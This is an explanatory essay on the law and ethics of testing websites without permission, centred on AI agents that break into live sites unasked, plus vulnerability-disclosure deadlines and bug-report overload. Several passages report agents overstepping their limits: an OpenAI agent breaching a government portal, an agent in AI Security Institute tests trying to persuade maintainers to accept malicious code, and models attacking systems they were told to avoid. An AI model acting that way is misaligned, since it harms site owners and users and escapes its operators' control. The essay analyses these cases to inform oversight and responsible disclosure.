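The government's plans suggest that it sees a gap in the law. On the same day, it released 18 recommendations from its rapid review and said it had accepted them all. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". One recommendation is to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company is responsible for developing a model that does harm and has not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

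Under such an offence, a court would not need to establish intent and could use a company's records to determine what it did to prevent the act. The offence would also reward monitoring, which the present law discourages. Much would depend on what counts as "reasonable steps", since monitoring every agent as it runs might be reasonable for OpenAI but impossible for a small firm. Information Age describes the offence as aimed at model developers, so it might not cover a business that carelessly runs someone else's model. The government has so far accepted only a recommendation to consider options.

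The planned AI regulator could also penalize companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or don't report incidents quickly.

### Suing, and telling people about their data

A website owner who can't get anyone prosecuted may still want compensation. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) names lawsuits under existing laws as one of the main near-term ways to get it, because new US federal legislation is moving slowly.

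The CFAA is an awkward basis for such a suit. Cohen and colleagues think victims could rely on recklessness or foreseeability, but the act lets people sue only over violations of it, so they would still have to prove the intent that is missing here. A negligence claim doesn't require intent, but the owner would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. Smith expressly left open whether such claims could succeed against Perplexity.

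A site's owner could also claim that the agent was a faulty product. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a plaintiff might argue that an agent lacked adequate guardrails, could take high-stakes actions without human approval, or had never been tested against foreseeable misuse. Courts would probably ask whether a safer design was feasible. A safer design should often be easy to show for an agent that looks up statistics, since a developer could have it stop and report when a site refuses its requests.

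The type of loss may be the bigger obstacle to negligence and product claims. When an agent reads some files and leaves, the owner mostly loses staff time and consultants' fees finding out what happened, and many US courts don't allow these claims for purely financial loss. The claims would be easy only if the agent did something worse, such as destroying property.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on who is responsible under English private law when AI causes loss, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*. The statement can guide judges but doesn't bind them.

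People whose data an agent reads may have their own legal claims. Australians can now sue over serious invasions of privacy, but Sparke Helmore warns that an individual may be unable to get evidence of what an AI company did, or to prove recklessness.

Data-breach laws place most duties on the organisation that held the data, which is usually the victim of the break-in. In Australia, an organisation covered by the Privacy Act that suspects a serious breach of personal data must assess it promptly. If it confirms the breach, it generally has to describe what happened and what information was involved, and recommend what people should do. In the EU, an organisation normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. These duties can apply even if the intruder meant well, so a volunteer who opens one stranger's invoice to prove a flaw may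 oblige the shop to investigate a breach.

These laws would not have required OpenAI to warn Services Australia sooner, because they protect personal information and the agent had apparently taken none. If an agent does copy personal records to its developer's servers, the developer may also have duties, because it then holds the data.

### The same request from three senders

Suppose a public library has an online catalogue with no login, and someone types an SQL injection into the search box. The injection changes nothing, but it makes the database return its version number, which visitors aren't supposed to see. Suppose also that different senders each make this same request.

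| Sender | US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Australian Criminal Code, section 478.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tester hired by the library | No offence | No offence |
| A volunteer the library has never heard of | Probably an offence, but federal prosecutors should decline the case | Probably an offence |
| An agent asked only to find a book | Probably no offence | Probably no offence |

The hired tester is safe under both laws because the library agreed to the access, provided that the contract covers the catalogue and the library controls the database. If a software company hosts the catalogue for fifty libraries, the tester needs that company's permission too.

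The volunteer intended to reach the database and knew that nobody had allowed it. Under the CFAA, the version number counts as information, even if it is worth nothing to the volunteer, and a request that failed could still be a criminal attempt. The 2022 policy should stop federal prosecutors from bringing charges if the volunteer was careful and reported the flaw, but a state prosecutor could still charge the volunteer under state law. The library could sue if its investigation cost $5,000 or more. In Australia, a defence lawyer might dispute whether a version number is restricted data, but the code has no exception for research, and the volunteer would depend on the prosecutor's discretion.

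Using an AI agent would not help the volunteer legally, because someone who tells an agent to look for flaws in the library's site intends the access just as much as someone who types the request. The agent could also make things worse by deleting a table of loans. There would then be both the intentional access and the damage that the CFAA's recklessness offence requires, and the volunteer could no longer count on the Justice Department's policy.

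The third sender is an agent whose user wanted a book that the catalogue didn't seem to list. The agent can't commit an offence, and neither its user nor its developer knew about the request. The developer's position would be weaker if it had seen its agents do this before and carried on. Otherwise, the volunteer, who also had no permission but meant to help the library, is in much more legal danger than the developer, whose agent attacked it by accident.

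## Whether it is right to test a site without asking

The law doesn't settle whether it is right to test a site without asking. Few people would think worse of the library's volunteer than of a company whose agent breaks in by accident, however the law treats them. Belgian law lets a well-meaning stranger test a small shop's website, but the shop's owner never agreed to it and may reasonably object.

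### Reasons not to ask

A shop's customers can't see whether its website protects their addresses, but they suffer if it doesn't. If the shop never checks, a stranger's test may be the only way for anyone other than a criminal to find a flaw.

Asking first is often impossible. For *Where Are the Red Lines?*, Hantke, Roth and colleagues emailed the standard webmaster address at 200,000 popular websites to invite the operators to a survey, and 159,009 of the messages (80%) bounced. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (2026), a review of how companies handle flaws, concludes that getting explicit consent is infeasible at the scale of the internet and that some useful kinds of scanning remain underused.

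Even when researchers can reach a site's owners, asking for permission changes the result. Owners who agree probably care more about security than those who never answer, and staff who expect a test may behave differently. Sandbox results may not apply to live sites either, since GPT-4 did far worse on real software than on the sites the Illinois team had built.

Attackers don't ask permission either. "At the end of the day, the bad guys do it," one penetration tester told Hantke's team. This is a good reason to think that one more harmless request will make little difference to a site that strangers probe every day, but it does little to justify doing anything more. The fact that burglars try door handles doesn't make it acceptable for neighbours to try them.

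The argument that testing protects users has a bigger weakness, because it holds only if someone then fixes the flaw. The owners who are hardest to reach for permission are also the hardest to warn. The Illinois researchers looked for neglected sites, found a flaw on one and had nobody to report it to. What they learned about agents may have been worth knowing, but it did not help the site's users.

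### What operators accept

Of the 119 operators who gave usable answers to the survey, 58% were comfortable with academic researchers scanning their servers for flaws and 33% were uncomfortable. Their answers depended heavily on what the researcher did.

| What the researcher does | Operators comfortable or somewhat comfortable |
| --- | --- |
| Makes the database pause briefly, to check for SQL injection | 69.7% |
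| Looks for files the owner has exposed by mistake | 67.2% |
| Requests another user's data by changing an ID | 66.4% |
| Sends an invalid request that happens to crash a server | 54.6% |
| Stores a script that runs in visitors' browsers | 39.5% |
| Reads the database's structure through SQL injection | 37.8% |
| Changes another user's data | 27.7% |

Hantke and colleagues asked about the last two cases only when an operator had not objected to a milder version, so all other operators are counted as not comfortable with those cases.

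These figures probably understate the share of operators who dislike being tested without consent. About 41,000 of the emails arrived, and roughly 3 in 1,000 recipients answered. The team suspects that security-aware operators were more likely to reply. Even if the 33% is accurate, someone who scans 1,000 sites will test about 330 whose operators dislike it, and cannot know which ones they are.

Two thirds of the operators were comfortable with a researcher requesting another user's data. But the privacy at stake is the user's, so the operators can hardly agree on the user's behalf. The team also interviewed five members of conference ethics committees. One called extracting any personal information an absolute red line, while two would have accepted this test if the researcher handled the data properly. All five were happy for the researcher to use dummy accounts instead.

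Testing burdens some site owners more than others. Some companies pay an outside security team per incident, so a false alarm costs them money, and cloud hosts may charge for the extra traffic. A bank has a department to handle data leaks, but one hobbyist pointed out that he would have to go to the data protection authority himself as soon as he noticed a leak of users' data.

The person who decides that the risk of a test is acceptable is usually the one who gains from it. Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey (2013), in *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, note that researchers are under pressure to publish, win tenure and deliver on grants, which can conflict with ethics. A start-up that sells a testing agent has at least as much reason to be optimistic about the risk.

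### The Menlo principles, and why careful people still disagree

Security researchers usually start from *The Menlo Report* (2012), which adapts the principles of a 1979 guide to medical and behavioural research. Applied to websites, its four principles come to roughly this:

- **Respect for persons.** People should decide for themselves whether to take part, and this covers everyone the research affects. In an unasked test, neither the owner nor the users have decided anything.
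- **Beneficence.** Researchers should seek the most benefit for the least harm.
- **Justice.** Burdens and benefits should fall fairly. A researcher who picks neglected sites because flaws are easy to find there puts the burden on the people least able to cope with it.
- **Respect for law and public interest.** Researchers should check the law, be open about their methods and answer for what happens.

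People who accept all four can still disagree about a particular test. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) traces many such disagreements to two ways of reasoning. In consequence-based reasoning, the right choice is the option with the best balance of benefits and harms. In duty-based reasoning, an act that violates people's rights is wrong even if its results would be good.

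In one scenario, researchers find a flaw in an implanted medical device. Nobody can fix it because the manufacturer has gone out of business, and the scenario assumes that nobody will ever exploit it. If patients hear about the flaw, some may have the device removed out of needless fear. The researchers should therefore keep quiet if they are judged by consequences, but if they are judged by duties, they should tell the patients, who have a right to know.

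Testing without permission can also set consequences against duty. Suppose a tester suspects that a clinic's booking site will show a patient's appointments to anyone who changes a number in the address. Opening one stranger's appointment would prove it. If the clinic then fixed the flaw, thousands of patients would be safer, and on consequences alone that benefit outweighs the harm of one brief look. On a duty-based view, the tester has invaded one patient's privacy without consent to help the others. The two views come much closer if the tester opens two accounts and tries to read the appointments in one from the other. The main complaint left would be from the clinic, which was not asked for permission.

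Kohno and colleagues don't say which kind of reasoning is right, and they warn researchers against using either to justify something they have already decided to do. Researchers can easily do this by counting the harm afterwards. Fang and colleagues reported no concrete harm from the flaw they found, but that is how the test turned out, and a case based on consequences has to rest on what the researchers could have known before they started.

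### Scanning the internet and deceiving Linux's reviewers

Researchers have been contacting strangers' computers on a large scale for over a decade. ZMap, a free tool released in 2013, can contact nearly every address in the internet's older numbering system and record which ones answer. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) counts 307 research papers based directly on its data. Some of the researchers also sent bulk warnings to the operators of vulnerable systems. Attackers use ZMap too, and two malware families incorporated it between 2021 and 2023.

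Researchers who scan this widely let operators opt out instead of asking for consent. The scanning machine identifies itself, and operators can write to a contact address to be excluded. *No Need for Black Chambers* (2015), a study of email servers, took this approach and got a fairly mild response. Automatic systems sent 52 of the complaints, another 16 were requests to be left out, and most of the others came from curious administrators, some of whom wanted to know how their servers compared. But the researchers learned only through a complaint that a bug in the mail server Dovecot had made part of the program crash, even though they had tested their method on low-powered devices beforehand.

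Offering site operators an opt-out is reasonable only when the first request is almost certainly harmless, because the opt-out does not protect them from that request. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021), a study that scanned for actual flaws and offered an opt-out, called such scanning a legal and ethical grey area.

In the other precedent, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to the developers who maintain Linux, without asking them first, to see whether they would notice. According to Kohno and colleagues, the researchers and their university's ethics board both failed to recognize that this was an experiment on people. A leading conference accepted the paper for 2021, but the researchers withdrew it after the developers objected.

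None of the deliberately flawed code reached the official version of Linux, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. But the study took up developers' time and damaged trust. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer, asked his colleagues to stop accepting changes from the University of Minnesota and to recheck all its earlier ones. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the university's computer science department apologised for the extra work its "inappropriately designed" project had caused. Linux's advisory board proposed writing a best-practice guide with researchers, according to *The TAB report on the UMN affair*.

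The Minnesota team had a real question to study, since an attacker could try the same trick, and the study damaged no software. Other researchers still condemned it because it used people's labor without their agreement. Testing a website without asking does the same whenever someone has to investigate the requests. In July 2026, an agent in the AI Security Institute's tests repeated much of the Minnesota study by accident when it tried to persuade maintainers to accept malicious code.

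### What conferences require

The Minnesota case helped to change the conferences' ethics rules. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 security researchers about ethics at the four leading conferences, and nine mentioned the case as a cause of the change. Two of the conferences set up ethics committees in 2022.

USENIX, a computing association that runs one of the four, went furthest. For 2025 it required every paper to discuss ethics, although it let authors depart from its detailed guidelines. More than 20% of first-round papers failed this requirement, mainly because they had no ethics section.

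For 2026, USENIX told authors to identify everyone their research might affect and to explain why they went ahead. Those who test live services without consent must first analyse the possible harm to the owner and the users. They must also consider other methods, even harder ones, and state which risks remained. They can't rely on a university board's approval or on earlier studies that did the same thing. Authors should report flaws as soon as they find them, unless they can argue convincingly for waiting. USENIX calls it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then write about how to avoid it. The Illinois paper's statement mentions only sandboxed websites, so it would almost certainly not meet these requirements.

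USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), for the 2027 conference, then loosened the rules by making the ethics appendix optional, though strongly encouraged. Reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds, and USENIX wants the serious effort on ethics to go to research with new or substantial risks, which should include research on agents that attack strangers' websites. Little may be lost by the change, since two of the junior researchers interviewed said they had copied ethics sections from other papers or used a language model to write them.

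These committees judge a study after it is over, when it is too late to prevent any harm. They also rarely recommend rejection. In 2022, one committee recommended rejecting two of the 67 papers that reviewers had flagged. The committees don't review the work of companies that never submit a paper.

The earlier study by Hantke and colleagues proposed an independent body that would approve scans in advance. When they asked operators about scans with such approval, the number who were uncomfortable fell from 39 to 15. Researchers may be less keen, since a service that let authors ask about ethics early closed for lack of interest, according to the 2026 interviews.

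### What agents change

A human tester who needs an hour for each site can disturb only a limited number of site operators. Agents remove that limit. Fang and colleagues called them trivial to run in parallel, and each run cost about $4. If a site operator spends half an hour on the resulting alerts, that time is probably worth more than the $4.

Agents also make advance review much harder. A scan sends every site the same request, so researchers can test it in a laboratory and show it to an ethics board. An agent writes each request after reading the last reply, and one kind of successful attack in the Illinois sandbox took 48 actions. Nobody can approve those actions beforehand because they aren't known until the agent chooses them. One ethics committee member named "fuzzing random stuff", or sending odd input to see what breaks, as another absolute red line. An agent is more purposeful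 than that and might notice that a site is struggling and stop, but an operator reading the logs would find it hard to distinguish its requests from fuzzing.

An agent may also go from detecting a flaw to exploiting it. A person who sees signs of a flaw can pause and decide whether to go further. The Illinois prompt included an instruction to pursue promising strategies to completion, which is sensible in a sandbox but amounts to an order to exploit on a stranger's site. Adding a rule against exploitation to the prompt may not be enough, since some models have attacked systems they were told to leave alone. Software outside the model should block any request the researchers haven't approved.

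Agents also let people test sites without any training in the ethics of doing so. *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025) describes researchers' ethical practice as craft knowledge, the kind people tend to pick up from colleagues. Someone running an agent at home has no such colleagues to learn from.

### Three ways to study agents on live sites

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show | Cost to others |
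| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive observation: the agent reads only what the site sends to any visitor | How many sites run outdated software, and whether an agent notices likely flaws | Whether a suspected flaw on the server is real | Some extra traffic |
| Probing without exploitation: the agent checks for a flaw without reading or changing anyone's data | How common a flaw is on sites whose owners never volunteered | How much an attacker could do with it | Staff time, false alarms and the occasional crash, all without consent |
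| Full exploitation on consenting sites | How far an agent gets, how it compares with people, and which flaws the owner confirms | How it would do on sites whose owners would refuse | Mostly the owner's, who accepted it, though users' data may be at risk |

Passive observation needs no permission as long as the agent behaves like an ordinary visitor. Researchers can even confirm some cross-site scripting flaws this way, entirely inside their own browser. The amount of traffic still matters, though. Agents sent 200,000 requests to the US Department of Education's site in a day, and most were only attempts to look up figures.

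Probing a site without exploiting its flaws is hard to judge. Hantke and colleagues advise researchers to look first for a method that avoids other people's servers. If none exists, the advice is that researchers should rehearse in a laboratory, send few requests, keep little data, check that each site stays up, identify themselves and offer an opt-out. A fixed check for one flaw can meet all these conditions. If the researchers can also warn the owners, the check is defensible on its consequences, and the remaining duty-based objection is that owners would want to be asked. Researchers can't rehearse what an improvising agent will do, so such an agent shouldn't probe other people's sites until its operators can reliably hold it to approved requests.

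A tester needs the owner's consent to exploit a flaw, because exploitation puts other people's data at much greater risk than a careful probe does and reveals little more. Even if the owner consents, the site's users haven't agreed to the test, so the tester should use test accounts and stop once the flaw is proven, as Reflectiz's agent did at the insurer's login.

Researchers can avoid much of the conflict by combining these designs. An agent can improvise on a private copy of widely used software, or within agreed limits on a consenting site. If it finds a flaw, researchers can write one harmless check, run it across the internet with an opt-out, and warn the owners of affected sites. This works only for flaws that many sites share. An outsider looking for errors in a company's own code should ask the company first.

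## Reporting a flaw in a website, and when to publish it

A tester who finds a flaw in someone else's website has to tell the owner and then decide when to tell the public. Under coordinated disclosure, the tester reports the flaw privately and publishes it only after a fix or a deadline. Security researchers developed this practice for software that people install on their own machines. It works less well for websites, and worst when an AI agent has already broken in without anyone asking it to look for flaws.

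### From suspicion to publication

Suppose a customer of an online shop suspects that she could open a stranger's invoice by changing the number in its web address. She should use two accounts of her own to check, access as little as possible, and stop testing once she has confirmed the flaw.

Next she has to find someone to tell. Many sites have a security.txt file, a short file at a standard address with contact details for reports. OpenAI's file lists a page on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, an email address, the company's disclosure policy and a key for encrypting messages. If the shop has no such file, she can look for a vulnerability disclosure policy, then try the company that hosts the site, and finally the national response team, which passes security warnings to organisations in its country. A host or a response team might have reached the owner whom the Illinois researchers couldn't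 find in 2024.

The researcher's report should explain where the flaw is, how to reproduce it and what an attacker could do with it. It should also name the accounts she used, so that the owner can find her requests in the site's logs. She and the owner then agree on a publication date, though some owners avoid giving one. Services Australia promises to acknowledge a report within five business days and to reply within 21 if it confirms the flaw, but it tells people not to share the details without written permission. It sets no date after which they can share them without it, so someone who follows the policy might never be able to publish.

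Once the owner has fixed the flaw, the person who reported it should test the fix. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. But a retest means attacking the live site again, so she needs the owner's permission. She can publish after the retest.

Publishing a flaw before it is fixed can also expose the finder to legal threats. According to iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026), Microsoft threatened legal action against researchers who had disclosed zero-days, but backed down after other security researchers protested.

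### How long to wait

The international standard on disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147, explains how a software maker should receive reports and publish warnings, but sets no universal deadline. The organisations that find or pass on flaws set their own. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has traditionally published 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws and forwards them to the makers, allows 120 days.

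The best-known deadline, 90 days, comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products. Project Zero (2019) defended it by arguing that attackers regularly find the same flaws as its researchers. If a company could put off a fix indefinitely, its users would remain exposed to those attackers without knowing it. From 2021, the team gave companies 90 days to produce a fix, plus another 30 for users to install it.

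On 13 November 2026 Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days it had given users to update before it published a flaw's details. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team would publish 90 days after each report, shortening the wait to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Its researchers now find several flaws a week in products where they once found a few a year, and language models have made attackers more likely to find the same ones. She also argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so withholding the details while users update gives a false sense of secrecy.

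The companies that receive most of Project Zero's reports worried that a sudden cut to the deadline would expose unfixed flaws while they were still learning to work faster. They also warned that a tight deadline would lead companies to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones from other sources, and that a company with no hope of meeting it might stop trying. The gradual schedule helps with the first and last worries, but not with the second, which should get worse as the deadline shrinks.

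Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a faster cut. From January 2027, the company will allow 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 for others, down from 90. It reports that separate finders are discovering the same flaws more often, but gives no figures. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical details, so the two companies disagree about whether this delay protects anyone.

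### Why a website is different

Their disagreement hardly matters for the shop's invoices, because the shop runs the only copy of its code. One fix protects every customer, and they have nothing to install. The owner can often switch off the faulty page within an hour and repair it later, so ninety days is far too long to leave it up.

The case for publishing a flaw on a fixed date is weaker for a website than for installed software. If a software maker ignores a flaw, publication at least lets users remove the program or block the attack. But an online shop's customers can't remove their invoices from its database. Publishing an unfixed flaw in the shop's website would show attackers which site to attack and how, without giving customers a useful way to respond.

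Even an announcement that doesn't describe the flaw could do damage. Willis (2025) described a trial in which Project Zero would announce each report within about a week, naming the company, the product and the deadline but giving no details. This reveals little about a flaw in an operating system with millions of lines of code, but an attacker told that a shop's dozen-page website has a flaw might find it in an afternoon.

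Flaws in websites also leave little public record. A flaw in software that people install usually gets a CVE identifier, a number in an international catalogue that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. OpenAI, like many companies, generally doesn't reserve one for flaws on its own servers, because nobody outside the company has to check whether they have the fix. The catalogue is therefore a poor guide to what agents have found on live websites. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new records in it from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 a year earlier, but an error like the shop's would rarely appear there.

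Other owners can learn from the type of mistake the shop made, though they may learn little from the specific mistake because their sites run different code. Reflectiz described the insurer's login error without naming the insurer, and any company that emails login codes can now check whether its site lets the browser choose the address. Once an owner has fixed a flaw, a finder can publish a lesson like this with very little risk.

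If the shop does nothing, the finder should contact the host, the national response team or the data protection regulator before going public. A regulator can put pressure on the shop without telling attackers how to get in. Finders should still be able to name the site publicly, since some owners respond to nothing else, but a fixed date is a bad way to decide when.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

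OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that the company finds in other people's software, including those its agents find. A security engineer reviews each report before OpenAI sends it privately, generally through the reporting channel the recipient has set up. OpenAI doesn't commit to a deadline and usually publishes only with the recipient's consent. It may publish without consent in some cases, for example when the recipient can't be reached or has been slow to act, and it reserves the right to depart from any part of the policy.

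Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* is more specific. Besides the deadlines, Anthropic promises to have a person confirm findings before sending them, label the ones that came from AI, and include a possible fix where it has one. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If nobody answers within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator. For a flaw that attackers are already using, it aims to publish after seven days.

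Neither company wrote its policy for an agent that breaks into a website unasked. Anthropic's promises apply only to open-source software and to closed software that it is authorised to test, so they don't cover the organisations that Claude broke into during its security tests. OpenAI's policy is vaguer. It includes discoveries from the company's own use of "third-party software and systems", which on a broad reading might include a research agent's visit to a government portal. But the rest of the policy is written for cases where OpenAI has found an error in a product and harmed nobody, and it doesn't address how to tell owners that an agent has already broken into their systems.

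Following the policy may even have slowed the Medicare notice. OpenAI prefers to report flaws through the recipient's own channel, which at Services Australia is a public inbox. But OpenAI was reporting a cyber-attack, even if an unintended one, and the agency's instructions say to report those through the Australian Signals Directorate, not the inbox.

Australia's planned AI law could make such reports compulsory. In *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that the government's review calls for AI companies to report both hacks of their systems and behaviour they did not design, which would include an agent breaking into a website unasked. But the report would go to the government, so somebody would still have to warn the site's owner, who might be a small business or in another country.

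### What a notice of a break-in has to add

A report on a flaw ordinarily explains what an intruder could do, but if an AI agent has already broken in, the owner also needs to know what the agent did. The AI company should list what the agent read, changed and left behind, such as a test file or a new account, so that the owner can clean up. If the agent saw a password, the owner has to change it, even if the agent never used it.

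The company should also send a log of the agent's requests in order, with exact times and the network addresses they came from. The owner can then pick out those requests in the site's own records and check whether any other suspicious activity remains. If it does, another intruder may have used the same flaw. Many sites delete their logs after a few weeks or months, so if the notice is late, the AI company may hold the only record of what happened.

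Those logs may contain the data the agent took. The company should encrypt them, say who has seen them, and keep its copy until the owner and any investigators have what they need. Then it should delete the personal data.

Compiling all this takes time, but a company can tell the site's owner on the first day which page has the flaw, when its agent got in and whom to telephone. The seven-day deadline that Project Zero and Anthropic have used when somebody is exploiting a flaw against real users is a closer comparison here than the 90-day one, because an agent that has broken into a live site has already exploited a flaw. Those seven days start only when the owner gets the report, so waiting that long to send a first warning would be too slow.

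### The risk of each day's delay

While a company keeps quiet, somebody else may find the same flaw. If others find it at a constant daily rate h, the chance that nobody finds it on a given day is about 1 − h. Multiplying that chance over T days gives about e^(−hT), so the chance that someone has found the flaw by then is about 1 − e^(−hT).

OpenAI took 83 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach. If the rate at which someone else would find the flaw were 0.1% a day, the chance that someone did so in that time would be about 8%. At 1% a day, it would be about 56%. Bot Mutiny counts 84 days because it uses the California date for the breach and the Australian date for the email, which would raise the 56% to 57%.

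| Daily rate of discovery by others | 7 days | 30 days | 83 days | 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.016% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% | 8% | 9% |
| 1% | 7% | 26% | 56% | 59% |

The rates of 0.1% and 1% are assumptions, since nobody has measured the rate for flaws in live websites. The lowest rate in the table is converted from the older estimate of 5.7% a year for privately held zero-days. That estimate concerns software and predates capable AI agents, and Anthropic and Project Zero both think it no longer holds. If it did, an 83-day delay would add little risk.

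OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 of the 83 days. If nobody else had found the flaw before then, the chance that someone found it during those 29 days is about 3% at the middle rate and 25% at the highest. Telling the agency promptly would have removed this part of the risk, except during the time the agency needed to fix the flaw.

A constant rate is also a simplification. A flaw that has survived for years was probably hard to find, but a new model can make it easy for many people to find in the same week. The three parties who reported the same PHP flaw within weeks of one another had all chosen a famous target. A forgotten statistics page attracts fewer testers, although it may have weaker defences. Some of the people who find a flaw will report it, which helps the owner.

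### More reports than anyone can fix

Owners receive far more reports than they used to, and for a while the main problem was bad ones. The developers of curl ended their bug bounty at the end of January 2026, after many poor AI-written reports had taken up volunteers' time. In March the Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for reports of flaws in widely used free software, stopped taking new reports because people were finding flaws faster than maintainers could fix them. Node.js, a popular system for running server code, then paused its own bounty payments, which had depended on money from the Internet Bug Bounty.

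Good reports can overwhelm maintainers too. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses the company's strongest models to secure widely used code. As part of the project, Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) says it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects by 2 November 2026. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of these reports (71%) and fixed 629 of the flaws (12%).

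Anthropic had logged 37,966 candidates, which its *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% of those to be real. However, Anthropic sent most of its reports, 3,225 of them, to maintainers without this review. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and Anthropic warns that these reports may contain false positives.

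Lbath and colleagues calculate that maintainers had fixed 25% of the flaws that a firm had reviewed and 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly. The difference suggests that review helps, but the two groups may also differ in severity and age. The rate was much higher for Google's Big Sleep, an AI system for finding flaws, whose operators send fewer, more carefully chosen reports. Companies and maintainers had fixed 82 of its 87 reported flaws (94%).

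Syzbot, an automatic tester for Linux that doesn't rely on a language model, sent developers 8,387 reports between 2019 and 2023, and they fixed 26% of the flaws within 90 days. Poor AI output therefore can't be the whole explanation for flaws going unfixed. People who receive reports in bulk seem to leave most of the flaws unfixed, whatever tool found them.

Anthropic has struggled to apply its own deadline to so many reports. Nearly three weeks after the ledger's launch, the security company VulnCheck noticed that ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without being published, and that 168 more would reach it within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that serious flaws were still overdue for publication and gave the maintainers another 30 days.

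### Weighing the remedies

Many owners want finders to prove a flaw before reporting it. Requiring proof should stop most of the reports that wasted the curl maintainers' time. However, Lbath and colleagues know of only two bounty programmes that require it, and neither has measured the effect. On a live website, the requirement also encourages testers to go further into the system than they need to, so an owner who wants proof should supply test accounts or hide a harmless secret for testers to find. Proof also doesn't help a maintainer who already has 50 real flaws to fix.

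Limits on volume address that problem directly, and Anthropic tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings. The right pace varies widely between projects. By the time Anthropic's researchers had checked and submitted their first flaw in the browser Firefox, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed it. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, asked them to send all their findings in bulk without checking each one. A project with two volunteers lacks the staff and tools that Mozilla has for sorting such reports.

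A limit also means that owners hear about flaws later. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger, but only 1,862 had been reported to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 were already known or unlikely to be fixed. For the rest, the deadline hasn't started, because it runs from the report. If others found the 4,147 at the assumed rate of 0.1% a day, they would find about four every day. Reporting the most serious flaws first, as Anthropic tries to do, reduces the harm but doesn't remove it.

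Including a fix with the report saves the maintainer some work. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had accepted 69% of the fixes from one programme. A person still has to check each fix, because in a benchmark, a model working alone introduced new flaws. The shop's customer can't write a fix because she has never seen the shop's code, but she can suggest that the server check who owns an invoice before showing it.

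Shorter deadlines are the hardest remedy to judge. Some evidence suggests that companies work to the deadline they are given. The Zero Day Initiative sets a 120-day limit, and in a sample of 1,417 of its cases, the median time to a released fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Google's Chrome team took a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026 to fix flaws that outsiders reported. The companies and their software differ, so the deadline explains only part of the gap, but some of the slower companies could probably release fixes sooner.

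Some flaws take longer to fix than a strict deadline allows. PHP's developers needed 68 days to finish their fix, so under a strict 30- or 60-day limit, a dangerous flaw would have become public before most of the web had any protection. Anthropic says it will negotiate over flaws that take longer to fix, while Project Zero plans to make only rare exceptions.

Publishing an unfixed flaw also does definite harm, because someone else will almost certainly learn of it. Without publication, the chance that someone else has found the flaw after 30 days is 3% at the assumed rate of 0.1% a day, and 26% even at 1% a day. A deadline can be justified only if the threat of publication makes enough other companies fix flaws faster to outweigh the harm to the sites and projects whose flaws are published.

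Some maintainers now have help meeting the deadlines. In June 2026 about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a shared response team that handles reports for critical open-source projects, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). The owner of a small online shop has no such team and may have to rely on whoever built the site or the company that hosts it.

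## Whether such findings help attackers or defenders more

Disclosure deadlines cover only the details of a particular flaw. Research on AI agents can also show that agents can break into websites, and how to make them do it. These three kinds of information help different people. In 2024, Fang and colleagues announced what their agent could do, but withheld most of the method and the name of the one live site with a flaw.

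### Capability, method and instance

A capability finding shows that agents can do something at all. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. News like this mainly helps people who have to plan. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Attackers learn that agents are worth trying, but this is much less useful to them than it was in 2024, because they can now download a capable model and test it themselves.

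A method is a way of getting agents to do the work, such as a prompt or a ready-made tool. GPT-4 did far worse without the Illinois team's prompt and documents, so withholding them probably slowed imitators down, though not for long. Happe and Cito describe an experiment from February 2025 in which newer models attacked a company-style network without added background material.

Some methods help website owners more than outsiders. Cloudflare has described how its agents look for flaws and check each finding against the source code. An attacker can use the same method on open-source software, but not on the private code behind a bank's website.

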